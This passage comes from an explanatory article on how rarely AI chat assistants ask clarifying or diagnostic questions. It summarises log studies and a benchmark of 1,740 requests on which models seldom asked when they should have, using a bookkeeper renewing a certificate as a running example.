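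Later log studies include *The Anthropic Economic Index Report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), which covers conversations with Claude. According to a summary by Anthropic, Claude estimated how many years of schooling someone would need to understand the inputs to each conversation. This measures the text's difficulty, which can differ from what the user knows. If the bookkeeper pasted a page of the hosting company's technical manual, the estimate would go up, even if she pasted it because she couldn't follow it.

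### How rarely assistants ask

A chatbot that can't tell what a reader knows can ask her. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) calls this monitoring, in which the explainer asks diagnostic and verification questions to find gaps in what the other person knows, then adjusts the explanation. The chatbot might ask the bookkeeper whether she has ever renewed a certificate, and later ask her to explain in her own words why the browser showed a warning.

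Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, counted questions in logs from Bing Chat and from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. GPT-4o-mini classified each message. Assistants clarified something in 2 per cent of their turns, while users did so in 6 per cent. Users also made about 16 times as many follow-up requests as assistants. In 45 per cent of their turns, assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for.

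Shaikh and colleagues conclude that language models are three times less likely than humans to clarify, but they compare the models with the people asking them for help, who have a different role. In another set of conversations, people played the assistant, and they also clarified in only 2 per cent of their turns. They differed more from the models in how much they said, giving more than the user had asked for in just 5 per cent of their turns. Users also corrected them less often, in 3 per cent of user turns compared with 18 per cent in the conversations with language models. Some of these differences may come from the tasks, which weren't the same.

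The 2 per cent includes every kind of clarifying question. "Which browser are you using?" counts, as does "Do you know what a certificate is?", but only the second is about the bookkeeper's knowledge. Questions about knowledge must therefore have been rarer still in these logs, though the figures don't show how much rarer. The logs come from older models, so current chatbots may behave differently.

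The researchers also built a test from 1,740 real requests. For about three quarters of them, the model should ask a clarifying or follow-up question, and for the rest it should answer directly. The seven models tested, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23 per cent, roughly what a program that never asked a question would score. They correctly handled 96 per cent of the requests that needed no question, but only 2 per cent of the others.

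Some of the expected questions are debatable. For a request that asks what causes tailbone pain, simply listing the common causes seems reasonable. The researchers had chosen the requests with a program that predicts from the first message how a user will continue, and its predictions were only modestly better than chance. They then used a version of the same program to signal when Llama 3.1 8B should ask a question, which raised its score to 54 per cent. That score overstates how well the method works, because similar programs had helped to choose the test requests. But it shows that even a small model will ask questions if something else determines when it should. Similarly, o1-preview asked questions in the persuasion game once it had to choose between asking and disclosing on every turn.
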